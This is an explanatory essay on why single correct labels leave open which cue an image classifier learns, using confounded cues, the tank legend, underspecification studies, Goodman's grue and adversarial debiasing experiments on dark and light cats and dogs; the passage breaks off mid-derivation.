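# Ambiguous labels and entangled representations: why one label per image does not settle what a classifier learns

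## What does a label tell a classifier, and what does it leave out?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into classes, such as "cat" and "dog". Engineers usually build one by collecting pictures, labelling each with its class, and running a learning algorithm that searches for a rule that reproduces the labels. Suppose every cat in the collection is black and every dog is white. A rule based on species gives the right label for every picture, and so does a rule based on fur colour. The two rules disagree about a white cat, but the collection contains none, so the labels do not indicate which rule the engineers wanted.

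Researchers discuss this problem under several headings, including "shortcut learning" and "spurious correlation", and it occurs in real applications as well as toy examples. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess reasonably well by combining this with the hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

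The black cats and white dogs fill two cells of a grid that has four:

| | Black fur | White fur |
|---|---|---|
| **Cat** | many pictures, all labelled "cat" | no pictures |
| **Dog** | no pictures | many pictures, all labelled "dog" |

A *label* is the single class name given to a training example. Species and colour are both *cues*, properties of the picture that can predict its label. The *intended cue* is the one the labeller had in mind, here species. When two cues predict the same label in every example, the training set is *completely confounded*; a handful of white cats would make it only *partly confounded*. Pictures from the empty cells are *conflicting images* because their cues predict different labels, as when a white cat's species predicts "cat" but its colour predicts "dog".

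### How a classifier learns from labels

The standard way to train a classifier is *supervised learning*, which uses examples paired with the right answers. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) illustrates it with a collection of images labelled "cat" or "non-cat". The algorithm compares the system's outputs with the labels, then adjusts the system's parameters to reduce the difference. The aim is a system that also classifies new images correctly.

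Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which do a long series of calculations using many adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes the pixels of a picture as input and outputs a probability for each class. A *loss* measures how far that output is from the label. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which for a single picture is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the labelled class. If a picture of a black cat is labelled "cat" and the network gives that class a probability of 60%, the loss is 0.51. At 90% it is 0.11, and at 100% it is zero. The training algorithm, *gradient descent*, calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over many rounds of pictures.

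The training algorithm is designed to minimise the sum of *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) over the whole training set, where *x* is a picture, *f*(*x*) the network's output for it, *y* the label and *L* the loss. The sum doesn't include the reason why *x* belongs in class *y*. In an ordinary classifier it doesn't even include the word "cat", because the network's target is 0 for one class and 1 for the other. Engineers who wanted a detector of black fur could have used the same pictures with the same zeros and ones, and training would have run in the same way. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) gives the example of a network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds, which receives images and labels but no information about what defines either kind of bird.

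The label also doesn't specify what happens inside the network. The network computes in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the previous layer into new numbers, called its activations. The pattern of activations that stands for a picture is the network's *representation* of it. *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) describes how a procedure called backpropagation indicates how to change the parameters that compute each layer's representation from the previous one. These changes are all calculated from the loss at the output. Nobody specifies what the layers in between should represent, or whether they should represent species separately from colour.

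Engineers normally test a classifier by splitting the collection at random, training on one part and testing on the other, the *held-out* part. This catches a network that has only memorised its training pictures. It cannot show whether a network trained on black cats and white dogs is relying on colour, because the held-out cats are also black and the held-out dogs are also white. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that training and test sets often share such correlations in practice, so test scores stay high and overstate how well a model will generalise.

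Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were larger and always sat at the top right or bottom left, while the moons sat at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules therefore fit the labels, based on shape, the number of white pixels, or location. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers broke the link between location and class, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing. It had learned location, which the held-out pictures could not have revealed because location still predicted the class in them.

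A conflicting image can also come from ordinary life. In *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, Khurshudov (2015) tested several image classifiers of the time on a picture of a sofa with a leopard-print cover. They classified it as a big cat, though one did so only after Khurshudov turned the picture on its side. Khurshudov guessed that spots are an easy cue for telling leopards from jaguars and cheetahs, and that the training pictures included too few spotted sofas for this cue to cause many errors. One sofa is weak evidence about how these networks worked in general, but the picture shows a leopard's coat pattern without its body shape, while photographs of leopards almost always show both.

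### Two other problems with the same name

People also call a label ambiguous when annotators disagree about it. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, measured this disagreement on CIFAR10, a standard collection of pictures in ten classes, including cat and dog. The pictures are only 32 pixels across, and some are hard to make out. The researchers collected 511,400 judgments on 10,000 pictures, about 51 for each, and trained networks on the full spread of answers instead of a single label. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR10 pictures, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of much less similar pictures.

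The gain is modest, and it depends on people disagreeing in ways that reflect what is in the picture. If the picture were a clear photograph of a black cat, all 51 people would choose "cat". Their answers would add nothing to the single label the network already had, and the colour rule would fit as well as before.

Other labels are wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the validation images of ImageNet-1k, a long-standing benchmark with 1,000 classes. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect and that 3.8% of the images contained no object from any of the classes. One snake labelled as a Saharan horned viper was a sidewinder, a near-identical species, which the annotators established by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Annotators can correct mistakes like this by looking again, though the work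 is laborious. Looking again at the black cats would not change their labels, because "cat" is already correct.

The same re-annotation found a problem closer to the cat-and-dog one. A third of the ImageNet pictures show objects from more than one class, but the original label covers only one of them, often because of the search query that fetched the picture. The label doesn't specify which object it refers to. Volkov and colleagues fix this by providing a fuller list of objects with a box around each. Boxes don't solve the cat-and-dog problem, because a box around a black cat contains both its colour and its shape, and the classifier could still learn either.

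In this case, every label is correct and every annotator would agree with it. But the labels do not indicate which property of the image each label is based on, and cleaner labels of the same kind would not either.

### The network that was supposed to find tanks

The best-known illustration is a story about the US Army. In the version that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky told in 2008, researchers wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each, and found that it classified the remaining 100 perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests, however, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the trees alone on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The training photographs filled only two cells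 of the grid, "tank, cloudy" and "no tank, sunny", and the held-out photographs came from the same two cells.

The tank story probably never happened. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen collected versions going back to the early 1990s and found that almost every detail varies. In a 1992 article, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and Stuart Dreyfus put the tanks in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud. In a version from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the photos differed because someone had developed the two rolls of film differently. In another, the angle of the shadows differed because the photographer had shot the tanks in the morning and the empty range after lunch. When a version cites a source, the citations lead only to another retelling.

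Gwern found a plausible origin for the tank story. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles about 50 years earlier, where a speaker presented a network for detecting tanks. Fredkin suggested to the speaker that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not report that anyone had confirmed this. Laveen Kanal and his colleague N. C. Randall did build a tank recogniser for aerial photographs at the company Philco-Ford in 1962–63, and Kanal said it worked well enough for the Army to classify the reports. Related studies by the group used a processing step that removed absolute brightness. Gwern conjectures that people came to repeat Fredkin's suggestion as fact, which would fit the dates and the lack of any record of such a failure.

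Classifiers do fail in this way, even if the tank story is untrue. Gwern lists several real cases, including one from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose group photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol. The student workers photographed one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, so the bubbles varied with the class. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a map of the pixels that influenced its output showed that it relied on the bubbles and not on the insects.

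Gwern nevertheless thinks the legend exaggerates the danger. Engineers now routinely change the brightness and colour of training pictures at random, and they tend to start from networks already trained on a large and varied collection, so a classifier is unlikely to end up relying on overall brightness. That is a fair point about brightness, but random changes of this kind protect only against cues that somebody has already judged irrelevant, and Dietterich's group had not thought of bubbles. Dietterich's advice was to randomise always, even without knowing what one is controlling for. Shuffling the order of the boxes would have broken the link between bubbles and insects. It would not help with the fur, because a cat's colour is present in every photograph of it.

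### What makes a cue a shortcut

The Dreyfus article drew a less familiar lesson from the tanks. When a network produces an unexpected association, we can say it failed to generalise, but we could equally say it had been "acting on a different definition of 'type'" all along. On that view, the rule about the weather summarises the photographs no worse than the rule about tanks does, and it becomes a mistake only once someone says what the photographs were for.

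Steinmann and colleagues formally define spurious correlations relative to a task and a set of features that count as relevant to solving it in the intended way. A correlation between the label and any other feature is *spurious*, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. If the task were to sort bird photographs by habitat, the water in the background would be relevant, and a correlation between the label and the bird's shape would be spurious. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious, because the definition does not depend on the correlation's strength.

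They also separate correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds on water, from those that data collection creates, such as Dietterich's bubbles. The black cats could be either kind. The photographer may have happened to visit a breeder of black cats, or the classifier may be meant for an island where all the cats are black.

Researchers use the term "spurious correlation" more loosely than its formal definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers to see why their authors called a correlation spurious. The most common reason, given in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation would not hold on new data. Other reasons were that it was irrelevant to the task (36%), that it was harmful (28%) and that a human would not use it (18%). Some papers gave more than one reason. Only 4% used the statistician's criterion,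 that the relation is not causal.

A classifier that learns something other than what was intended usually fails on new data, as the one that relied on the hospital token did, but not always. Bell and Wang point out that the brightness of the night and the height of the tide are correlated only because the moon governs both, yet someone who predicted tides from moonlight might still do fairly well. Gwern raises a similar doubt about a program for detecting skin cancer that gave higher risk scores when a doctor had marked the spot in purple ink. The ink is useful evidence if doctors everywhere keep marking the spots that worry them, but it may be misleading in a clinic with other habits.

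Here, a *shortcut* is a cue that is unintended and that fails when the correlation breaks. Fur colour on the island meets only the first condition. If colour and species stayed correlated there forever, the colour rule would make no errors, and no test on the island's animals could distinguish its answers from those of the species rule. Steinmann and colleagues would still call fur colour a shortcut, because the engineers meant species. The difference would not matter to an owner who needs only the right name for each animal, unless someone brought in an animal that broke the correlation, such as a white cat.

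Requiring the rule to work everywhere does not settle the question either. Bell and Wang observe that no function can generalise to every possible distribution, because some distributions reverse whatever correlation the function uses, and that researchers rarely say which distributions they have in mind. Whether white cats will appear depends on where the classifier is used, and a training set of black cats and white dogs contains no information about that.

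## How many rules fit the same labels, and why do more labels of the same kind not help?

A classifier can judge an animal's species only from what is visible, chiefly its shape, so take the two cues to be shape and colour. A rule must then give an answer for each of the four cells in the grid. The labels fix the answers for black cats and white dogs. The answers for white cats and black dogs can be anything, which makes four rules:

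| Rule | Black cat | White dog | White cat | Black dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape: "cat" if cat-shaped | cat | dog | cat | dog |
| Colour: "cat" if black | cat | dog | dog | cat |
| Both required: "cat" only if cat-shaped and black | cat | dog | dog | dog |
| Either suffices: "cat" if cat-shaped or black | cat | dog | cat | cat |

The two mixed rules are easy to overlook. A network that learned the "both required" rule would classify every black dog correctly, so an engineer who tested it only on black dogs would conclude that it had learned shape.

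The number of rules grows very fast with the number of cues. *K* cues with two values each can combine in 2^*K* ways. When the cues always agree, the training set contains only two of these combinations. A rule can assign either label to each of the other 2^*K* − 2, so 2^(2^*K* − 2) rules fit the labels. Suppose the cats were also all indoors and the dogs all on grass. There would then be three cues, and 64 rules would fit. Four cues give 16,384 rules, and five give more than a billion. Of the 64 rules for three cues, three use a single cue and six use two. The other 55 use all three, as a majority vote does.

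This count of the rules that fit the labels doesn't predict what a network will learn. Most of the 16,384 rules are odd ones that no engineer would propose. But a photograph has far more than four properties, and few of them have only two values.

Each label on a picture from an empty cell halves the number of rules that still fit. A white cat labelled "cat" eliminates "colour" and "both required", and a black dog labelled "dog" then leaves only "shape". With four cues, eliminating every rival would take a labelled picture from each of the 14 empty cells. But if the engineer assumes that the intended rule uses a single cue, two well-chosen pictures are enough. Another black cat eliminates nothing, because all the remaining rules already classify it as a cat.

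### Why the odds do not change

Counting treats all the rules alike, but a learner might consider some more probable than others. Bayes' theorem gives the odds between two rules after seeing the labels:

P(colour | labels) / P(shape | labels) = [P(labels | colour) / P(labels | shape)] × [P(colour) / P(shape)]

The last fraction is the *prior odds*, which the learner holds before seeing any labels. The fraction in square brackets before it is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable each rule makes the labels. Suppose the labellers mislabel 1% of pictures. A black cat then has a 99% chance of being labelled "cat" under both the colour rule and the shape rule. After *n* such pictures, all labelled correctly, both likelihoods are 0.99^*n* and their ratio is 1. A learner that starts with odds of three to one for colour still has those odds after ten million such pictures.

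A white cat has a 99% chance of being labelled "cat" under the shape rule and a 1% chance under the colour rule. Seeing one white cat with that label multiplies the learner's odds for shape by 99, which moves them from 3:1 for colour to 33:1 for shape.

More pictures of black cats can't separate two cues that agree in every picture, but they do help a network recognise cats in unusual poses. They also eliminate rules that fit a small sample by accident, for example because the first 20 cats all faced left.

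The argument assumes that the choice of pictures carries no information about the rule. A learner that knew somebody had picked the pictures to teach a particular distinction could draw conclusions about the rule from that choice, but ordinary training doesn't provide this knowledge.

In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) prove a related result for language models trained by reward. When two quantities are correlated only because a hidden third one affects both, a reward based on those two alone gives a model no reason to reject the false belief that one causes the other. Their remedy is to set one quantity deliberately and observe the other, much as an engineer might look for a white cat.

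### What a good test score guarantees

All four rules score 100% on held-out pictures of black cats and white dogs, and a larger test set doesn't change this. By Hoeffding's inequality, if a network is tested on *n* pictures it wasn't trained on, its true accuracy is within √(ln 40 / (2*n*)) of the measured accuracy, with 95% confidence. That is 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 pictures and 0.14 points for a million. But "true accuracy" here means accuracy on further pictures from the same source, which has no white cats, so the guarantee doesn't distinguish the colour rule from the shape rule.

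Other bounds do cover a change of source. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give the usual form:

|acc_*D*(*f*) − acc_*D′*(*f*)| ≤ *d*(*D*, *D′*)

Here acc_*D*(*f*) is the accuracy of the classifier *f* on the original source *D*, acc_*D′*(*f*) is its accuracy on the new source *D′*, and *d* is a distance between the two sources, such as the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two sources. Suppose 20% of the animals at the new source are white cats or black dogs, and the rest are like the training pictures. The distance is then 0.2, so accuracy can fall by at most 20 points. The colour rule loses exactly 20 points and the shape rule loses none, so both satisfy the bound. If every animal at the new source has conflicting cues, the distance is 1 and the bound allows any accuracy.

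### A few white cats in the training set

Real collections usually contain some exceptions. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) simulates them in a common way, by making the unintended cue agree with the label in a fraction γ of the *n* training examples. The two groups in which the cues agree have γ*n*/2 examples each, and the two conflicting groups have (1 − γ)*n*/2 each. With 10,000 pictures and γ at 99%, there are 4,950 black cats, 4,950 white dogs, 50 white cats and 50 black dogs.

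The four rules no longer tie. The shape rule fits the labels of all 10,000 pictures, each mixed rule fits 99.5% and the colour rule fits 99%. If labellers mislabel 1% of pictures, as before, the 100 exceptions favour shape over colour by a factor of 99^100, or about 10^199. An ideal learner choosing among these four rules would be almost certain of the shape rule.

A network isn't restricted to these four rules, and using colour alone removes most of its training loss. A network that gives each of two classes a probability of 50% has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.693. One that relies entirely on colour, and gives the class that colour indicates a probability of 99%, has an average loss of 0.056. The network can remove the remaining loss by learning shape, or by continuing to use colour and memorising the 100 exceptions. Either way, it fits every training label. A network that memorised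 the exceptions would still classify about 99% of held-out pictures correctly, because only one in 100 of them is an exception, but it would misclassify nearly every new white cat.

Large networks can memorise this much. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) note that modern networks commonly reach zero training error even when some labels are wrong, which requires memorising the wrong labels. In one experiment, they trained small networks to tell handwritten digits below five from the rest. The digits' colour was correlated with the label, and some labels were corrupted at random. They then tested the networks on correctly labelled digits with a weaker link between colour and label. When few training labels were wrong, networks that did better on data from the original source also did better on these digits. When many were wrong, networks that did better on the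 original source did worse on these digits.

More data made this worse in a simplified version of the problem, a linear classifier with noisy labels. As the training set grew, the classifier became more accurate on the original source but less accurate on the new one. At a fixed error rate, a larger set contains more wrong labels, and the classifier fitted them by using more of the irrelevant features. Unlike these mislabelled exceptions, the white cats have correct labels and share a shape that a network could learn. So the experiments show that networks can memorise exceptions and that this can be harmful, but not that a network would memorise the white cats.

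### When one label per picture is enough

A single class name can identify the intended cue if the pictures are varied enough. *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* (Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2023) introduces Clevr-4, a set of computer-generated pictures that makes this easy to see. Each picture shows one to ten simple objects, all of the same shape, colour and texture, with ten options for each. The researchers drew the shape, colour, texture and number of objects independently, so a picture's colour gives no information about its shape.

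The same pictures can therefore have four different sets of labels. Vaze and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on each set and tested it on new pictures. Its accuracy was 99.1% for texture, 100% for shape and colour, and 96.8% for count. Nothing but the labels indicated which property to learn. If the labels were textures, a rule based on colour would have been right for only about one picture in ten, and training would have used the many errors to correct it.

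One grouping of the pictures can't match four independent sets of labels, so something has to determine which set it matches. Here the labels did that. When the researchers instead had an algorithm sort the pictures into ten groups without labels, using the representations of large pretrained networks, the result depended on the network. The groups from DINOv2 matched the shape labels 98.1% of the time and the colour labels 11.6% of the time, which is about chance. The groups from MAE matched colour 64.7% of the time and shape only 13.5%.

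The collection also did not need to include every combination of the four properties. The main version of Clevr-4 has about 8,400 pictures, fewer than the 10,000 possible combinations, so many combinations are missing. The labels can still identify the cue because any two properties disagree in thousands of pictures. This does not eliminate every conceivable rule, but it is enough if the network tends to learn rules based on one property. In the pictures of black cats and white dogs, color and species never disagree, so the labels cannot identify which of the two is the cue.

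### Networks that tie on the test and differ elsewhere

Nobody has a complete list of the cues in real photographs, so there are no cells to count. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found an indirect way to detect the problem. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. A number called the *random seed* controls the random choices in training, such as the network's initial parameters and the order of the pictures. They trained the same kind of network on the same data many times, changing little or nothing except the seed. They checked that the held-out scores were nearly equal, then ran "stress tests" on the networks, using data that differed from the training data in some specific way.

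In one case, 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, were trained on ImageNet. The copies classified about 76% of ordinary held-out pictures correctly, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, average accuracy fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to about 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures did not predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

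The researchers also studied BERT, a language model that engineers first train on a large body of text and then adapt to particular tasks. They used five seeds for the first stage and 20 for the second, which gave 100 models for each task. Models with similar benchmark scores differed in how strongly they relied on stereotypes about gender and occupation, for example in deciding whether "she" referred to a nurse or a doctor. In a third case, models that predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records differed in how they responded when the researchers altered information about the time of day and the ordering of laboratory tests. Both kinds of information reflect how a hospital runs as well as how ill the patient is.

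This method can reveal ambiguity but can't rule it out. If the network were strongly biased towards colour, 50 copies trained on black cats and white dogs would all learn the colour rule. Every copy would label white cats as dogs, so the stress test would find no spread, even though the shape rule fits the training labels equally well. *Underdetermination*, in which several rules fit the labels, is therefore different from D'Amour and colleagues' *underspecification*, in which a training procedure actually returns different models.

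Later work has confirmed the main finding but suggests that the differences between seeds are often small. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and separated real differences in their accuracy from chance variation on a particular test set. The standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on pictures like the training ones and 0.257 points, over seven times as large, on sketches of the same classes. Choosing the best seeds also helps little. On CIFAR-10, the quarter of the networks that did best on one half of the test pictures did only 0.02% better than average on the other half.

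In medical imaging, this kind of variation can affect which model researchers report as better. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) includes the variation between seeds in the statistical comparison and finds that a claim of superiority then needs stronger evidence.

The main contrary evidence comes from Miller and colleagues, who trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and found that accuracy on a new source usually followed accuracy on the original one very closely. On several new versions of CIFAR-10, a straight line accounted for over 99% of the variation between models, after a standard rescaling of the accuracies. If this were true everywhere, held-out scores would be a good guide to performance on new data.

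Miller and colleagues report exceptions to this pattern. One is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue samples from several hospitals, used to train models to detect tumours. Among models with 95% accuracy on samples from the original hospitals, accuracy on samples from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports real data on which models with better held-out scores did worse on a new source. Researchers who kept only the models with the best held-out scores would have discarded the ones that generalised best.

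These results are compatible because the sources changed in such different ways. The rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set was meant to follow the original method closely, so a cue that worked on the old pictures would mostly work on the new ones. A set of white cats and black dogs reverses one of the cues. The four rules all score 100% on held-out pictures, so no line through those scores could predict that they score 100%, 0%, 50% and 50% on an equal mix of white cats and black dogs.

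In the closest experimental match to the cats and dogs example, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of opening and closing brackets as true or false (*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*). Every true string in the training data had equal numbers of both brackets and was properly nested, as in "(())". Every false string had neither property. A counting rule and a nesting rule therefore both fit all one million training examples. Like the white cats, strings such as "))((" get different labels from the two rules, because the numbers are equal but the nesting is wrong.

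The researchers trained 270 networks, and all of them reached at least 99% on held-out strings of the kind used in training. On 1,000 strings where the two rules conflict, most networks followed either the counting rule or the nesting rule. Networks with two or three layers could learn either one, depending partly on the random seed. A million examples did not determine which rule a network learned, as the likelihood argument implies.

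On the conflicting strings, a few single-layer networks answered "true" if the first bracket was an opening one and "false" otherwise. This rule is wrong for half of the false strings in the training data, so the networks can't have been using it there. A network can therefore behave according to one rule on familiar data and another elsewhere. The count of rules includes such cases because it places no restriction on the empty cells.

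### Grue and gavagai

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the same problem for science in general in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Every emerald examined so far has been green, which seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is examined before some future time *t* and is green, or is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so the same observations fit the claim that all emeralds are grue. The two claims disagree about emeralds not examined before *t*, which make up the empty cell.

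Waiting until *t* would settle this case, but there is another version of "grue" for every later time. Goodman argued that we should prefer "green" because people have long used it successfully in predictions. This reason comes from outside the observations and plays the same role as the prior odds in Bayes' theorem. A newly initialised network has no such record of past use for the words "cat" and "black".

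In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagines a linguist visiting a people whose language is entirely unknown to outsiders. The linguist notices that they say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit", and pointing at more rabbits can't settle which, because one is never present without the other. The linguist is worse off than the engineer, who can easily find a white cat, because a rabbit without rabbit parts is impossible. The linguist's situation is more like that of an engineer on the island where every cat will always be black.

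People still learn what "green" and "rabbit" mean, so they must rely on something besides the examples they see, and so must a classifier. Machine learning researchers call this *inductive bias*, meaning anything other than the data that makes a learning method prefer one rule over another when both fit.

### Would it help to choose the simplest rule?

The obvious bias to recommend is simplicity. Only four of the 16,384 rules for four cues use a single cue, so a learner that preferred short rules could ignore nearly all the others. It would also prefer "green" to "grue", at least if it described emeralds in English.

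Which rule is simplest, however, depends on the language used to describe it. Goodman pointed out that someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" (the same idea with the colours exchanged) would need to mention time *t* to define "green", so "green" would be the complicated word for them. With the cats and dogs, "it is a cat" and "it is black" are about equally short in English, so simplicity doesn't favour either rule. But a network receives pixels, and it could almost tell a black animal from a white one by averaging the brightness in the middle of the picture. Telling a cat from a dog by shape takes a much longer calculation, because it means finding ears, muzzles and legs in any position and from any angle. Measured by the length of the calculation, the simplest rule is colour.

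Even the 100 exceptions may not be enough to change this. One way to define the simplest rule is as the one that takes the fewest bits to write down, including a list of any exceptions. Specifying which 100 of the 10,000 pictures are exceptions takes about 800 bits, or 100 bytes. The shape rule would therefore be simpler only if describing the difference between cats and dogs took at most 100 bytes more than describing the difference between black and white. A program that recognises cats by shape is far longer than that. With ten million pictures and the same 1% of exceptions, the list would grow to about 100 kilobytes, and the shape rule would be more likely to give the shorter total. So more data of the same kind can help an ideal learner that prefers the shortest description when the confounding is partial. When the confounding is complete, there are no exceptions to list, and the colour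 rule stays shorter however many pictures there are.

How simple a rule is for a network also depends on how engineers set the network up. Li and colleagues varied the *weight decay*, a setting that pushes parameters towards zero and that engineers often use to encourage simpler solutions. Weight decay made two-layer networks more likely to learn the nesting rule, but it made networks with one or three layers more likely to learn the counting rule. Whether trained networks tend to learn simple rules in general is a separate empirical question. Even if they always did, an engineer who wanted a detector of cats would get a detector of black fur if the labels were the same ones that an engineer who wanted a black-fur detector would supply.

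## What happens when a network is trained only on dark cats and light dogs, and can debiasing repair it?

In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) hand-sorted 25,000 labelled photographs from a cats-and-dogs competition on the website Kaggle into dark animals, light animals and others. They left out the others, such as dalmatians and white cats with dark brown stripes. This gave one set of 10,047 pictures of dark cats and light dogs, and a second set of 6,738 pictures of light cats and dark dogs. Species and colour are completely confounded within each set, and every picture in the second set is a conflicting image for a network trained on the first.

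### Eleven training sets

Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, measured how a network's accuracy changes as the confounding weakens. Their practical examples include a driver-assistance system that estimates the risk of aquaplaning. Engineers can photograph safe roads anywhere, but driving on flooded roads is dangerous, so they have to take those pictures at a special facility. Standing water and the facility's background then always appear together in the training images.

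The researchers used photographs of dark and light cats and dogs. They set aside 20% of the pictures in each of the four groups as a test set and built eleven training sets of 2,469 pictures each from the rest. The first contained only dark cats and light dogs. In the second, 10% of the cats were light and 10% of the dogs were dark, or about 247 conflicting images in total. The share of reversed colours rose by ten percentage points with each set, until the last contained only light cats and dark dogs.

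They trained a ResNet-18 on each set from random initial parameters rather than starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet, because ImageNet already contains several thousand pictures of dogs. The table gives the average test accuracy over three training runs. The last two columns are for debiasing methods, which try to stop a network from using an unintended cue.

| Reversed colours in training | No debiasing | Three earlier debiasing methods | Reimers and colleagues' method |
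|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.7% | 59.0–61.7% | 61.5% |
| 10% | 80.0% | 77.4–78.5% | 80.1% |
| 20% | 84.5% | 80.9–82.9% | 85.5% |
| 30% | 85.2% | 83.4–84.2% | 86.3% |
| 40% | 85.9% | 85.0–87.0% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 85.9% | 85.3–86.6% | 86.0% |
| 60% | 86.6% | 83.7–86.0% | 85.6% |
| 70% | 84.4% | 83.5–85.4% | 85.9% |
| 80% | 82.9% | 82.0–82.6% | 83.6% |
| 90% | 77.3% | 73.1–75.8% | 79.1% |
| 100% | 61.2% | 60.4–61.2% | 61.6% |

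Without debiasing, accuracy rises steeply at first and then levels off as conflicting pictures replace ordinary ones. Replacing the first 247 raises it from 62.7% to 80.0%. The next 247 add 4.5 points, and the 740 after that, which bring the set to an even mix, add only 1.4. The total stays at 2,469 pictures, so the gain comes entirely from which cells they fill. That total is enough for the network to reach 85.9% when trained on the even mix, so a shortage of pictures doesn't explain its low score without conflicting pictures.

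The sizes of Kim's two sets give a rough estimate of how much of the 62.7% comes from colour. Reimers and colleagues' 2,469 pictures were 14.7% of their collection, which implies a total that matches Kim's 16,785. If the test set takes a fifth of each combination of colour and species, about 60% of it is dark cats and light dogs. A rule based only on colour would then score about 60% after training at 0%, and about 40% after training at 100%, because it would have learned that dark animals are dogs.

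At 0%, the network's accuracy is within three points of the colour rule's. If it classified 95% of the familiar combinations correctly, it got only 15% of the conflicting images right. At 100%, its accuracy is 21 points above the colour rule's, and the same calculation gives 39%. The network may have learned more about shape from light cats and dark dogs than from the opposite pairing. Or the researchers may have balanced the test set, which would fit the nearly symmetric results. A colour rule would then score 50% at both ends, and the estimates for conflicting images would be about 30% and 27%. Either way, both networks misclassified most conflicting images, but neither seems to have ignored shape altogether.

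Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) later measured this more directly in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*. They started with 8,037 dark cats and light dogs and 80 conflicting images. As one step in a debiasing method, they filtered out most of the conflicting images to train a network that relied on colour as heavily as possible. On average, about 7,100 dark cats and light dogs and eight conflicting images remained. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on these correctly classified 94.4% of new images of dark cats and light dogs, but only 13.4% of conflicting images.

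The figure varies between studies. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, trained the same kind of network from scratch on all 10,047 of Kim's dark cats and light dogs, and it classified 40.3% of light cats and dark dogs correctly. That is below the 50% expected from guessing, but well above the 0% that a pure colour rule would score. These researchers had used conflicting images to choose their training settings, which may account for some of the difference between the two studies.

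### Removing colour from the representation

The methods in the table belong to a family called *adversarial debiasing*. They are meant to remove information about an unintended cue from a network's representation, so that the network can't base its answer on that cue. Someone must first identify the cue and label it in every training picture.

In Kim and colleagues' version, a feature extractor turns the picture into a list of numbers, called features. One predictor estimates the species from these features, and another estimates the colour. The extractor and the species predictor learn to classify the animals in the usual way, while the colour predictor learns to recover the colour. The extractor also learns to make the colour predictor fail, because the algorithm reverses the sign of the colour predictor's gradient before passing it back to the extractor, so a change that would have helped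 to predict colour hinders it instead. If training works as intended, even a well-trained predictor can't recover the colour from the features, but the species predictor still works.

Kim and colleagues write the goal as minimising

*L* + λ · *I*(colour; features)

where *L* is the ordinary classification loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *I* is the *mutual information*, which measures how much the features reduce uncertainty about the colour. It is zero if they reveal nothing about colour. If half the animals are dark and the features reveal which ones, it is ln 2, or 0.693.

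Now suppose that colour and label agree in every training picture. Whatever the features reveal about colour, they reveal exactly as much about the label, so *I*(colour; features) equals *I*(label; features). With two equally common classes, the lowest average cross-entropy loss that any predictor can reach from the features is 0.693 − *I*(label; features). The whole objective then becomes

0.693 − *I* + λ*I* = 0.693 − (1 − λ)*I*

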